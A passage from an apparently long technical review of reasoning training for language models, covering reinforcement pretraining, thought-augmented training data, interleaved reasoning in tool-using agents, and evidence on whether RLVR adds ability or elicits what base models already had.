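| Next-token prediction, equal computation | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

The equal-data baseline is weak because it made only about 28 updates, with batches of 6 million tokens, while RLP made 200. The equal-computation baseline is more informative, and RLP beat it by 5.3 points. RLP also worked on text that was not in question-and-answer form, reaching 41.7% with academic papers.

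The same team compared the two reinforcement methods on this small model, using an equal number of rewarded tokens. RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%, hardly more than the model scored before this training. RPT's developers had used a much larger model that could already reason, so this result may not hold for stronger base models.

The length of the thoughts mattered more than any other setting. With a limit of 64 tokens, RLP lowered the average score to 11.5%, far below the untrained model's. The average was 38.9% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2% with 2,048.

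### Adding reasoning to the text itself

Another approach, which might take less compute, is to put reasoning into the training text and keep the ordinary next-token loss. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B read each document and write the thoughts an expert might have about it, which they appended to the document. They trained two models with 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with the added thoughts and one without.

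The model with thoughts saw about a third as many documents as the model without them, but scored 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with 19.2%. It averaged 43.9 across five benchmarks, close to the 46.8 of Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on 150 times as many tokens. The gap between the models with and without thoughts widened when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both on 350,000 of R1's traces. The model with thoughts then solved 35.2% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 1.0% for the other model.

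This is distillation at an earlier stage, because Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason. Writing the thoughts took about 20,000 processor-hours on A100s. Training the 8-billion-weight model takes about 5 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate of six per weight and token, or roughly 11,000 processor-hours on A100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Generating the thoughts may therefore have taken about twice as much processor time as training. However, developers can reuse the text to train other models, whereas reinforcement learning requires new thoughts from each model it trains. Wang and colleagues say that RPT requires substantially more computation than their method.

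*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) added questions with worked answers to the pretraining text. The researchers pretrained 8-billion-weight models on a trillion tokens, with this reasoning data making up either 20% of the mix or none of it. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the models with early reasoning data led by 19% on expert-level benchmarks. Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning can't make up for weak pretraining. But every model received the same kind of fine-tuning, on 4.8 million examples, so the models with early reasoning data had seen 200 billion more tokens of it. Part of their lead may come from the amount of reasoning data rather than its timing.

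Their results also suggest that variety and scale matter most in pretraining, and quality in fine-tuning. Adding a small set of high-quality traces to an already varied pretraining mix showed little benefit at first but produced a 4% gain after fine-tuning.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, combined both approaches in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, inserted thoughts into web pages and mathematical text, and Llama-3-8B learned to imitate the result. In a second stage, Llama wrote its own thought and continuation, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether the continuation matched the original closely enough. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) identifies a limit of RPT and RLP, which is that their rewards depend on predicting the exact tokens rather than on the meaning of the text. Judging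 the continuation addresses this limit.

The table shows Llama's average accuracy on five benchmarks in per cent, before and after a final round of RLVR on mathematics questions.

| Mid-training | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Original text | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Text with inserted thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 33.9 | 38.4 |

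Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, got worse with mid-training instead. Its average across five scores fell from 59.0% to 47.4% after training on the original text and to 42.9% after training on text with inserted thoughts. Reinforcement learning then brought it back to 59.5%. A developer whose base model has already seen plenty of reasoning may therefore gain nothing from adding more in this way.

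### What remains after post-training

Most developers will train a model further, so the lead that remains afterwards is a better measure of early reasoning training than the initial gain. The table gives these leads in percentage points. Benchmarks differ between rows but are the same, or nearly the same, within each row.

| Early training | Compared with | Lead before post-training | Lead after |
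|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14B | The starting model | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| RLP, Qwen3 1.7B | Next-token prediction on the same text | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, Nemotron 12B | Ordinary pretraining | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning in mid-training, Llama-3-8B | The same model without that stage | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| Text with inserted thoughts, Llama-3-8B | The original text | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Text with appended thoughts, 8B from scratch | The original text | 15.9 | 30.8 |

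RLP's lead over ordinary training shrinks during post-training, by half in the small model and by 85% in the large one, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that its gains "compound with post-training". The scores themselves do keep rising, but later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning evidently teach much of what RLP had taught. The 12-billion-weight model also gained 25 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from only 250 million tokens. That is too little text to add so much knowledge, so RLP probably taught the model to use and present knowledge it already had.

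RPT kept its lead after later training, but that training used only 256 questions. The leads from reasoning-rich text grew with later training. That text came from models that had already been trained to reason, so the student could learn reasoning from it that it would rarely have found by itself. None of these studies compares such text with reinforcement learning at equal total compute, including the compute used to generate the thoughts. On present evidence, a developer with a strong teacher and a weak base model is better off starting with reasoning-rich text, and reinforcement learning can add a few points afterwards.

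A small controlled experiment supports adding a stage, called mid-training, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems. With the same amount of computation, mid-training on problems just beyond the pretraining range, followed by reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. In a separate test, reinforcement learning helped models apply their skills to a new type of story problem when simple examples of that type made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1%.

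### The scale of the evidence

All the reinforcement learning experiments on language described here started from a pretrained model. The largest model had 14 billion weights, and RLP's reported runs used at most a billion tokens of text. The earliest checkpoint RLP started from was a Nemotron model trained on 4 trillion of its planned 20 trillion tokens. RLP raised that checkpoint's accuracy on GSM8K from 29.6% to 81.4%, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues didn't continue it through the rest of pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether starting early improves the finished model.

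The evidence for pretraining on reasoning-rich text is stronger, since it includes models trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. But Microsoft AI used thirty times as many tokens to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, which became a strong reasoner even though the company added no synthetic thoughts to the pretraining text.

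## Reasoning inside agents that act

A language model can also work as an agent, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and using what they return. On each turn, the model writes a trace and then an action, usually a tool call. The program around the model, called a scaffold or harness, runs the call and adds the result (the observation) to the model's context. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

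Suppose an agent has to find out why a program prints dates one day early. It writes that the time-zone conversion is a likely cause and opens the file that handles it, but the file uses a single time zone throughout. In its next trace, the agent can drop that idea and look at how the program rounds timestamps. A plan written before the first tool call could not have used what the agent found in the file.

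Developers can prompt a model to write a thought before each action, or train it to reason between tool calls by default, which they call interleaved thinking. They can also have a separate planning module write the whole plan first and another part of the system carry it out. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ReWOO, which plans separately to reduce the overhead of going back and forth with the model.

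### ReAct and early fine-tuning

The best-known prompted version is *ReAct* (2022). It extends an agent's set of actions, *A*, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is then an action that changes the context but nothing outside it. People made the examples for the prompt by typing their thoughts above the actions they took. With a few such examples, ReAct had an advantage over earlier methods that only reasoned or only acted.

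Later work questioned why ReAct prompting, which interleaves reasoning with actions, helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined tasks such as AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. It traced performance to the similarity between the examples and the task, rather than to the interleaving or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, also affected the results. A prompted agent may therefore do well by copying a similar solution, so its success gives little reason to expect that it will succeed on an unfamiliar task.

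ReAct also included a first fine-tuning experiment. According to *FireAct* (2023), a fine-tuned PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat a prompted one with 540 billion on HotpotQA. The smaller model had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained for the task.

FireAct extended this to distillation by training on ReAct trajectories from a strong model. The trajectories came from several tasks and prompting methods, and some included a reflection at the sixth and tenth rounds, where the agent could change its strategy. In one example, the agent switched from searching for films to searching for directors.

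The fine-tuned agent no longer needed examples in its prompt. Removing them saves more computation in an agent than in a single answer, because the agent's context includes the examples on every turn. If they take up 2,000 tokens, the model processes 20,000 tokens of examples over a ten-turn task, unless the system can reuse earlier computation.

### Interleaved thinking as a trained behaviour

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes how to train this behaviour at scale. M2 uses about 10 billion of its 230 billion weights for each token. Its trajectories can run to 192,000 tokens and include thousands of actions.

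Training began with supervised fine-tuning on trajectories that alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. The developers sampled many trajectories and kept those that passed checks suited to the task. For application-building tasks, the model that wrote the trajectories had detailed expert instructions in its prompt, such as to write a specification first and test its own work. The developers then removed parts of those instructions from the training examples so that the model being trained would learn to do these things without being told.

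In the reinforcement learning that followed, each training example was one turn, made up of the context so far, the model's trace and its tool call. A turn's advantage was the sum of the rewards from that turn onward, minus a baseline. A thought could therefore get credit for a useful tool call that it led to several turns later.

The reward used to train M2 combined task success, a bonus for finishing quickly, and process rewards for features such as correct tool-call format and well-structured reasoning. The training therefore partly constrained how the model wrote its reasoning, which a reward for results alone would not have done.

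### Keeping earlier traces in the context

Once the model has acted, the scaffold can keep the trace or delete it. In the example of the wrong dates, deleting it would leave a record that the agent opened the time-zone file and what the file contained, but not the conclusion that time zones weren't the cause. The model might then have to work that out again, or might go back to suspecting time zones. The M2 report argues that such losses accumulate over many turns and make it harder for the model to correct itself.

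MiniMax (2025) published a test of this on M2, comparing scores with earlier traces kept and with them removed.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Traces kept | Traces removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | General questions that need tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
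| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The later M2 report says the gains were particularly large in deep search and software engineering. These figures support the claim about search, but the software benchmark had the smallest gain. That benchmark has 500 tasks, so its gain of 2.2 points is 11 tasks, which could be chance. One possible reason for the small gain is that code, error messages and test results already record much of what an agent has learned.

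The test also removed traces from a model that had trained with them, so it does not show how well a model would do if it had learned to work without them. It is still good evidence that M2's users should keep the traces. Many were not doing this because a widely used programming interface had no way to send them back to the model.

Keeping earlier reasoning traces in the context gives the model more to process on each turn. If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning on each of 50 turns, it writes 25,000 tokens in total. Turn 2 has 500 earlier tokens of reasoning in its context, turn 3 has 1,000, and so on, and these add up to 612,500 tokens over the whole task. Systems can store and reuse most of that computation, but the traces still take up space in the context. In the company's own search evaluations, the scaffold dropped all the model's earlier replies and tool results once they filled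 more than 30% of the maximum context.

### Rewarding thoughts through the actions that follow

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, trained two small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. They first turned written solutions into trajectories of thoughts, code and results. Some included deliberate failures, such as corrupted code or a false timeout message, followed by a recovery. The models then learned to imitate the trajectories.

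For reinforcement learning, the researchers split each reference trajectory into turns. The model saw the correct history up to a turn, then wrote its own thought and action. If the format was right, the reward was the textual similarity between its action and the reference action:

$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{number of matching characters}}{\text{length of the action} + \text{length of the reference}}$$

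This process reward ignored what the thought said, so any thought was acceptable if it led to a similar action.

A wrong call can score higher on text similarity than a correct one. If the reference is `print(17*23)`, the equivalent call `print(23*17)` scores 0.75, while `print(17*28)`, which gives the wrong number, scores 0.92.

The table shows percentage accuracy, with averages over seven benchmarks.

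| Training | AIME 2024, 7B | MATH-500, 7B | AMC 2023, 7B | Average, 7B | Average, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without thoughts | 15.0 | 65.6 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 32.6 |
| Imitation with thoughts | 38.3 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 43.8 | 46.4 |
| Imitation with thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 40.4 | 84.7 | 64.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

Including thoughts in the imitation data raised the averages by 12 to 14 points, and the new reward added another 3 to 5. Two of the 14 individual scores fell during reinforcement learning, although He and colleagues describe the improvement from stage to stage as monotonic.

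The first comparison doesn't show that thoughts have to come between actions. The baseline wrote no thoughts, and most competition problems benefit from written reasoning wherever it appears. A model that reasoned at length once and then used its tools would have been a better control.

In a second test, more directly relevant to agents, keeping earlier thoughts in the context improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, or just over one more problem out of 30. The effect is in the same direction as the result for M2, although these tasks are much shorter, with synthetic trajectories averaging only about four turns.

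### When a reasoning step lowers accuracy

Tool selection gives a less favourable result. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained models to search a library of about 16,000 tools and list the ones a request needs. For a family holiday in Thailand, for example, the model had to find one tool that lists diving sites and another that finds accommodation. The reward credited searches that found a needed tool for the first time, and a correct final list.

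The standard version searched without writing a thought first. The researchers also trained a version that reasoned before each search. The table compares the two on "Match", the share of requests for which the list of tools was exactly right, and on F1, which gives partial credit and penalizes both missing and unnecessary tools.

| Model | Match without reasoning | Match with reasoning | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
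|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.531 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.278 | 0.226 | 0.513 | 0.462 |

The one improvement was about 11 of the benchmark's 765 requests. It may also be an error in the paper, because the smaller model's results with reasoning are identical, on all four overall measures, to those the paper gives for a different method on a smaller library. The larger model did worse on both measures with the added reasoning, which is therefore more reliable evidence against it.

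Dai and colleagues observed that thoughts often just paraphrased the request when nothing in training rewarded their quality. The length limit may also have been a problem. Responses in training could have at most 5,000 tokens, including search results, and eight searches could return more than that. If the reasoning version had the same limit, its thoughts left less room for search results.

Built-in reasoning modes did no better in the same test. Turning thinking on lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B. None of these models had been trained on this task, so general training in reasoning evidently does not guarantee good searches.

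### Competition between thinking and using tools

Tool use is often optional, so a model that has learned to reason at length can keep thinking instead of calling a tool. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen models that answered questions about images and could run Python, search the web or zoom in on part of an image. During GRPO training with a reward for the final answer, only 20–35% of responses used a tool, and the share did not grow steadily.

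GRPO can discourage tool use even where it might help. Suppose two of eight responses use a tool and both fail, while three of the other six succeed. Each tool-using response then gets an advantage of −0.77. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Neither case trains the model to try a better tool call.

Kang and colleagues found that when a model used tools on a question, all its tool-using responses failed in about 40% of cases, compared with about 25% for responses without tools. They take this as a sign that tool calls are fragile, but there were usually fewer responses with tools, and all the responses in a smaller group are more likely to fail. If every response independently had a 40% chance of success, two would both fail 36% of the time and six would all fail about 5% of the time.

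The low rate of tool use came from the earlier fine-tuning, in which about 25% of the examples included a tool call. The rate was 27% at the start of reinforcement learning, and training on outcomes mostly preserved it.

To change this, the researchers looked for questions on which every tool-using response had failed. They kept the thought that preceded a failed call and sampled new calls from that point. Tool use rose by 28 percentage points during training, and the 8-billion-weight model's average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 60.5% with ordinary GRPO to 62.3%. Simply adding a reward bonus for tool calls lowered the average on four of the benchmarks from 51.9% to 50.8%. A model therefore needs to learn which calls are worth making, and a low rate of tool use is not in itself a fault.

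### When reasoning between actions pays

The length of a task matters because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent can't recover from a wrong action, and reasoning before each action raises the chance of choosing correctly from 98% to 99%. Over five actions, the chance of success rises from 90% to 95%. Over 50 actions, it rises from 36% to 61%. On a long task, even a small improvement per action can justify many tokens of reasoning.

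Reasoning between actions also helps more when observations can change the plan. An agent looking up the weather in five named cities can plan all five searches at once, and further thoughts would only slow it down, but an agent tracing a fault can't plan so far ahead. ToolSearcher's results partly fit this pattern. On requests that combined tools from different categories, the hardest kind in the benchmark, reasoning before each search raised F1 from 0.294 to 0.302 for the larger model and from 0.284 to 0.327 for the smaller one. On the simplest requests, the larger model's scores fell by seven to eight points.

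In DeepTool, very short limits on each thought sometimes gave lower accuracy than no thinking at all, especially on hard problems, because they left the reasoning shallow or unfinished. As the limit increased, accuracy rose and then levelled off, earlier on easy problems than on hard ones. A developer should therefore compare several limits, and a version without thoughts, on the intended task.

### What a scaffold still adds

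Training can replace the part of a scaffold that prompts the model to think before it acts. The scaffold still runs the tools, controls what stays in the context and can divide work among several copies of the model. During training, the M2 developers varied the scaffold so that the model would not depend on one arrangement of tools.

The choice of scaffold still affected results. FriendliAI's *MiniMax M2.5*, a hosting company's page about a later model in the series, gives SWE-bench Verified scores for two coding scaffolds. M2.5 scored 79.7 with Droid and 76.1 with OpenCode, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.9 and 75.9. Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by three to four points, whereas the two models were less than one point apart on the same scaffold. These are a vendor's figures for a single benchmark, but they show why comparisons of trained agents should use the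 same scaffold.

Models can now write some of this software themselves. The M2 report describes how M2.7, the latest model in the series, revised a programming scaffold over 100 rounds without human help. It analysed failures, changed the code and tested the results, adding features such as a check for repeated loops. Performance on the company's internal tests rose by 30%, but if those tests also guided the revisions, part of the gain may be specific to them.

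## Whether training adds ability or brings out what was there

Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt scores in most of the experiments described so far, in R1-Zero's case from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. The starting model may already have been able to solve the problems, so that training only made it succeed more often. In that case, the starting model's ability limits what training can achieve, and better prompting or sampling might produce much of the same gain. Alternatively, training may have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, and further training could keep extending the range of problems it can solve.

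### Comparing models over many attempts

The usual test compares pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If training only made the model more reliable, its lead should vanish as k grows, because the original model will eventually find the same solutions, but if it learned something new, it should stay ahead.

The table shows the chance of solving a problem at least once, assuming independent attempts.

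| Chance per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 27% | 72% |
| 0.05% | 0.8% | 3% | 12% |

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A model that succeeds half the time scores only four points higher on this measure, pass@64, although it is ten times as reliable. Conversely, a model with a 0.05% chance of success per attempt will usually fail all of 256 attempts, and a researcher may then record a rare ability as absent.

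Lucky guesses are also a problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights. They gave each base model and its trained counterpart the same prompts, without worked examples. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models scored higher with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts. The results were similar for programming, where guessing rarely works.

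The researchers also checked traces by hand. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the base model had solved 25, and 24 of those had at least one sound trace. On AIME 2024, it had solved seven such problems, and five of the six clear cases had a sound trace. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's traces reasonably high probabilities. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

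Distillation widened that range in the same study, presumably because a teacher's traces contain steps that the student would never have sampled. But the teacher may have learned those steps through reinforcement learning, as R1 largely did.

In reply, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates how well base models reason, because a right answer can follow wrong reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Suppose a model never reasons soundly about a problem but still gets the right answer in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@256 on that problem is 99%, but its CoT-Pass@256 is zero. Wen and colleagues report that, by this measure, RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

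The objection is right in principle, but it's unclear how much of Yue and colleagues' result it explains. They checked traces by hand and found them mostly sound, though they covered only a handful of AIME problems. A stricter measure also needs a reliable judge of reasoning, and automatic judges make mistakes.

### Two small runs with opposite results

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether training raises or lowers coverage, the share of problems solved within many attempts. Verma compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 updates on 30 mathematics problems. Accuracy on one attempt rose by 2.1 points, but coverage within 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma concluded that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model without expanding its abilities, and cancelled a longer run.

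Pass@64 fell by only one problem, from 20 solved to 19, which is not evidence that coverage shrank. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the starting model never solved, which is more informative. If training had given each of these problems a one-in-four chance of becoming solvable, all ten would have stayed unsolved only about 6% of the time. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Verma calls the result decisive for this set-up but not a universal theorem.

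Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion weights, through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage (pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They write that this proves the knowledge was already there.

The model's high pass@256 score (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) at the first checkpoint shows that it could already reach most of the answers, but the later rise in that score is, if anything, evidence that training adds ability. That evidence is weak, because the rise amounts to about three of the 128 problems tested. The first checkpoint had also already been through 200 updates, on top of earlier fine-tuning, so the experiment has no untrained model to compare with.

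For their second argument, Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's hidden states. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, so the model's internal signs of a mistake had hardly changed. Another classifier could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, but hardly at all during the reasoning. This is reasonable evidence that the signs of a mistake, one ingredient of reasoning, stayed constant after update 200. It doesn't show what happened earlier or whether the model uses those signs.

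A benchmark average can also hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. Training can eliminate coverage only on problems that the base model sometimes solved, and the losses matter most on those it solved rarely, where making many attempts helps most. Training will look harmful on a benchmark with many of these rarely solved problems.

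Training doesn't always reduce coverage. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models only to make wrong responses less likely, without rewarding right ones. This improved on the base model at every *k* up to 256. Penalizing wrong responses lets the model spread its probability over many alternatives, while rewarding right ones concentrates it on the solutions the model already finds most often.

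### Borrowing the trained model's decisions

Pass@k measures only results. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead changed how a base model generates text and measured how much of the gain from training each change reproduced. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

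If training only makes the base model's likely responses even more likely, a sampler might do the same without training. Power sampling, a method by Karan and Du, aims to draw whole responses in proportion to their probability raised to a power. With a power of 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. There are too many possible responses to compute this exactly, so the method approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and keeping or rejecting each new version.

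Karan and Du had reported that power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit there, about 18% of the gain from training for this model. On AIME, power sampling did no better than picking the most probable token every time. It also made the model repeat itself more, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

This is evidence against the claim that training only makes the base model's most likely responses even more likely, but not against the broader claim that the base model could already produce the solutions. Suppose a model can write only two responses, a wrong one with probability 0.6 and a right one with probability 0.4. Power sampling raises the probability of the wrong response to 0.84, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability of the right one. Sharpening of this kind should therefore fail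 on problems the model usually gets wrong, under either hypothesis. A longer limit or more rewriting steps might also have helped.

In the main experiment, both models read the same text at every step. If their most probable next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token. Otherwise it sampled from the base model. Their most probable tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's token there raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered the whole gain for this pair of models and about 87–89% for two other pairs.

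The difference between the models is therefore concentrated in a small number of choices, but that doesn't make it small. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's. At 4%, about 250 tokens per response were borrowed, and each one affects everything that follows. A strong chess player could rescue a beginner's game by choosing one move in 25, and that wouldn't show that the beginner knew those moves. The trained model also has to run at every step to find where the two models disagree.

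The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", and every hybrid response began with "Alright". The researchers therefore tried starting the response with "Alright" and letting the base model write the rest. The table compares this with the other changes.

| What generated the response | Right on one attempt (%) | Solved within 16 (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
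| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 | – |
| Base model after "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35% |
| Base model after "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 35.0 | 17% |
| Base model after "Alright", using its own top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100% |

The base model in the second row was not trained further, so that part of the gain comes from bringing out ability it already had. The size of this part is uncertain, because the base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and adding one more word from the trained model's usual opening halved the benefit.

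The fourth row separates two effects. At a disagreement, the hybrid both stops sampling at random and adopts the trained model's choice. Less randomness alone added 1.5 points after the opening, and the trained model's choices added another 3.7. Those 3.7 points are the part of the gain most likely to reflect something learned, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the base model would occasionally have made the same choices.

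The trained model wrote the reflective word "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%. When the hybrid solved problems that the base model had always failed, three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary words, and about 2% were opening or pause words. More frequent reflection, which R1-Zero also showed, is therefore not enough. Its timing seems to matter, though the researchers tested only fixed rules and not, for example, a program that learns when to insert a pause.

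They then repeated the pass@k test with hundreds of samples per problem. The table gives percentages for all 120 problems.

| What generated the responses | *k* = 1 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 64 | *k* = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The first two rows repeat Yue and colleagues' finding, with the base model matching the trained model at 256 attempts. The hybrid then solved about six percentage points more of the problems than either. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response reached only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response.

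A trained model's own coverage can therefore understate how much its decisions help. Training made the model's responses much more alike, which in this test seems to have offset what its better decisions could have added. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't show that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

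### Where the elicited reasoning came from

The opening words of a response made a much larger difference in other models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, searched for openings that made a base model's sampled answers agree with one another, which requires no answer key. Starting Olmo-3-7B's response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The version of Olmo trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting Qwen3-14B's response with "Alright," raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%.

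The opening also helped when the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, so longer responses didn't explain the gain. In their own runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65. When they supplied the opening throughout training, further updates added little.

These results are compatible with the 35% from Zhang and colleagues, because an opening can recover most of the gain when reinforcement learning has changed little else. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 updates on the relatively easy MATH problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on harder problems and tested the opening word only on AIME.

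The researchers traced the effect to Olmo's training data. Its mid-training data included synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which opened with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated mid-training. Opening with "Chicken" now gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, up from 2.4% without the edit and about the same as "Okay" (38.3%). When they also used "Okay" to introduce questions in the data, the model responded to that opening by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

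This experiment shows why "already in the base model" is ambiguous. Olmo's elicited reasoning depended heavily on traces that developers had put into its training data. Much of what reinforcement learning brings out in such a model may come from earlier imitation, so it is weak evidence of what a model would learn from ordinary text alone.

### Changes inside the model

Measurements of the model's internals also suggest that short training runs mostly change presentation and a few uncertain choices. Verma measured how much training had changed the probability of each token in a base model's own continuations of 32 mathematics texts. The half of the tokens about which the model had been least certain accounted for 99.8% of the change, and the least certain 5% accounted for about half of it. The measure is somewhat biased towards this result, because a nearly certain token can hardly become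 more probable. However, training did not make such tokens much less probable either, although it could have.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, studied the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state down into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They used the same autoencoder for every checkpoint, which let them follow the same features through training. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas.

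They then added those features to the base model's hidden states, a technique called steering. With strict scoring, which required the answer in a set format, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. They estimated that steering recovered about 80% of the gain overall. With lenient scoring, which ignored the format, accuracy changed only modestly. So steering reproduced the part of the gain that came from putting answers in a form the scoring program could read. This result can't show that the base model already had all the reasoning that longer training might produce.

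Another 2,000 updates raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Training seems to have fixed the format first and improved the reasoning later. About 86% of the growth in features took place within the first 50 updates, but Bangera and Gupta began measuring at update 200, which is a reason for caution about their study.

Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. When they sampled the untrained model 64 times, it solved all 29, and 23.5% of its single attempts on these problems were correct. Most of the problems had counted as failures only because the comparison used one attempt. The result is good evidence that gains on easy problems can come from improved reliability alone, but it has little bearing on hard problems.

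### Reinforcement learning needs a first success

Researchers can use an artificial task to establish what a model knew before reinforcement learning. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 47215 into 72154 and then 02154. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both kinds. Some models had also seen 100 or 300 examples of such combinations before reinforcement learning.

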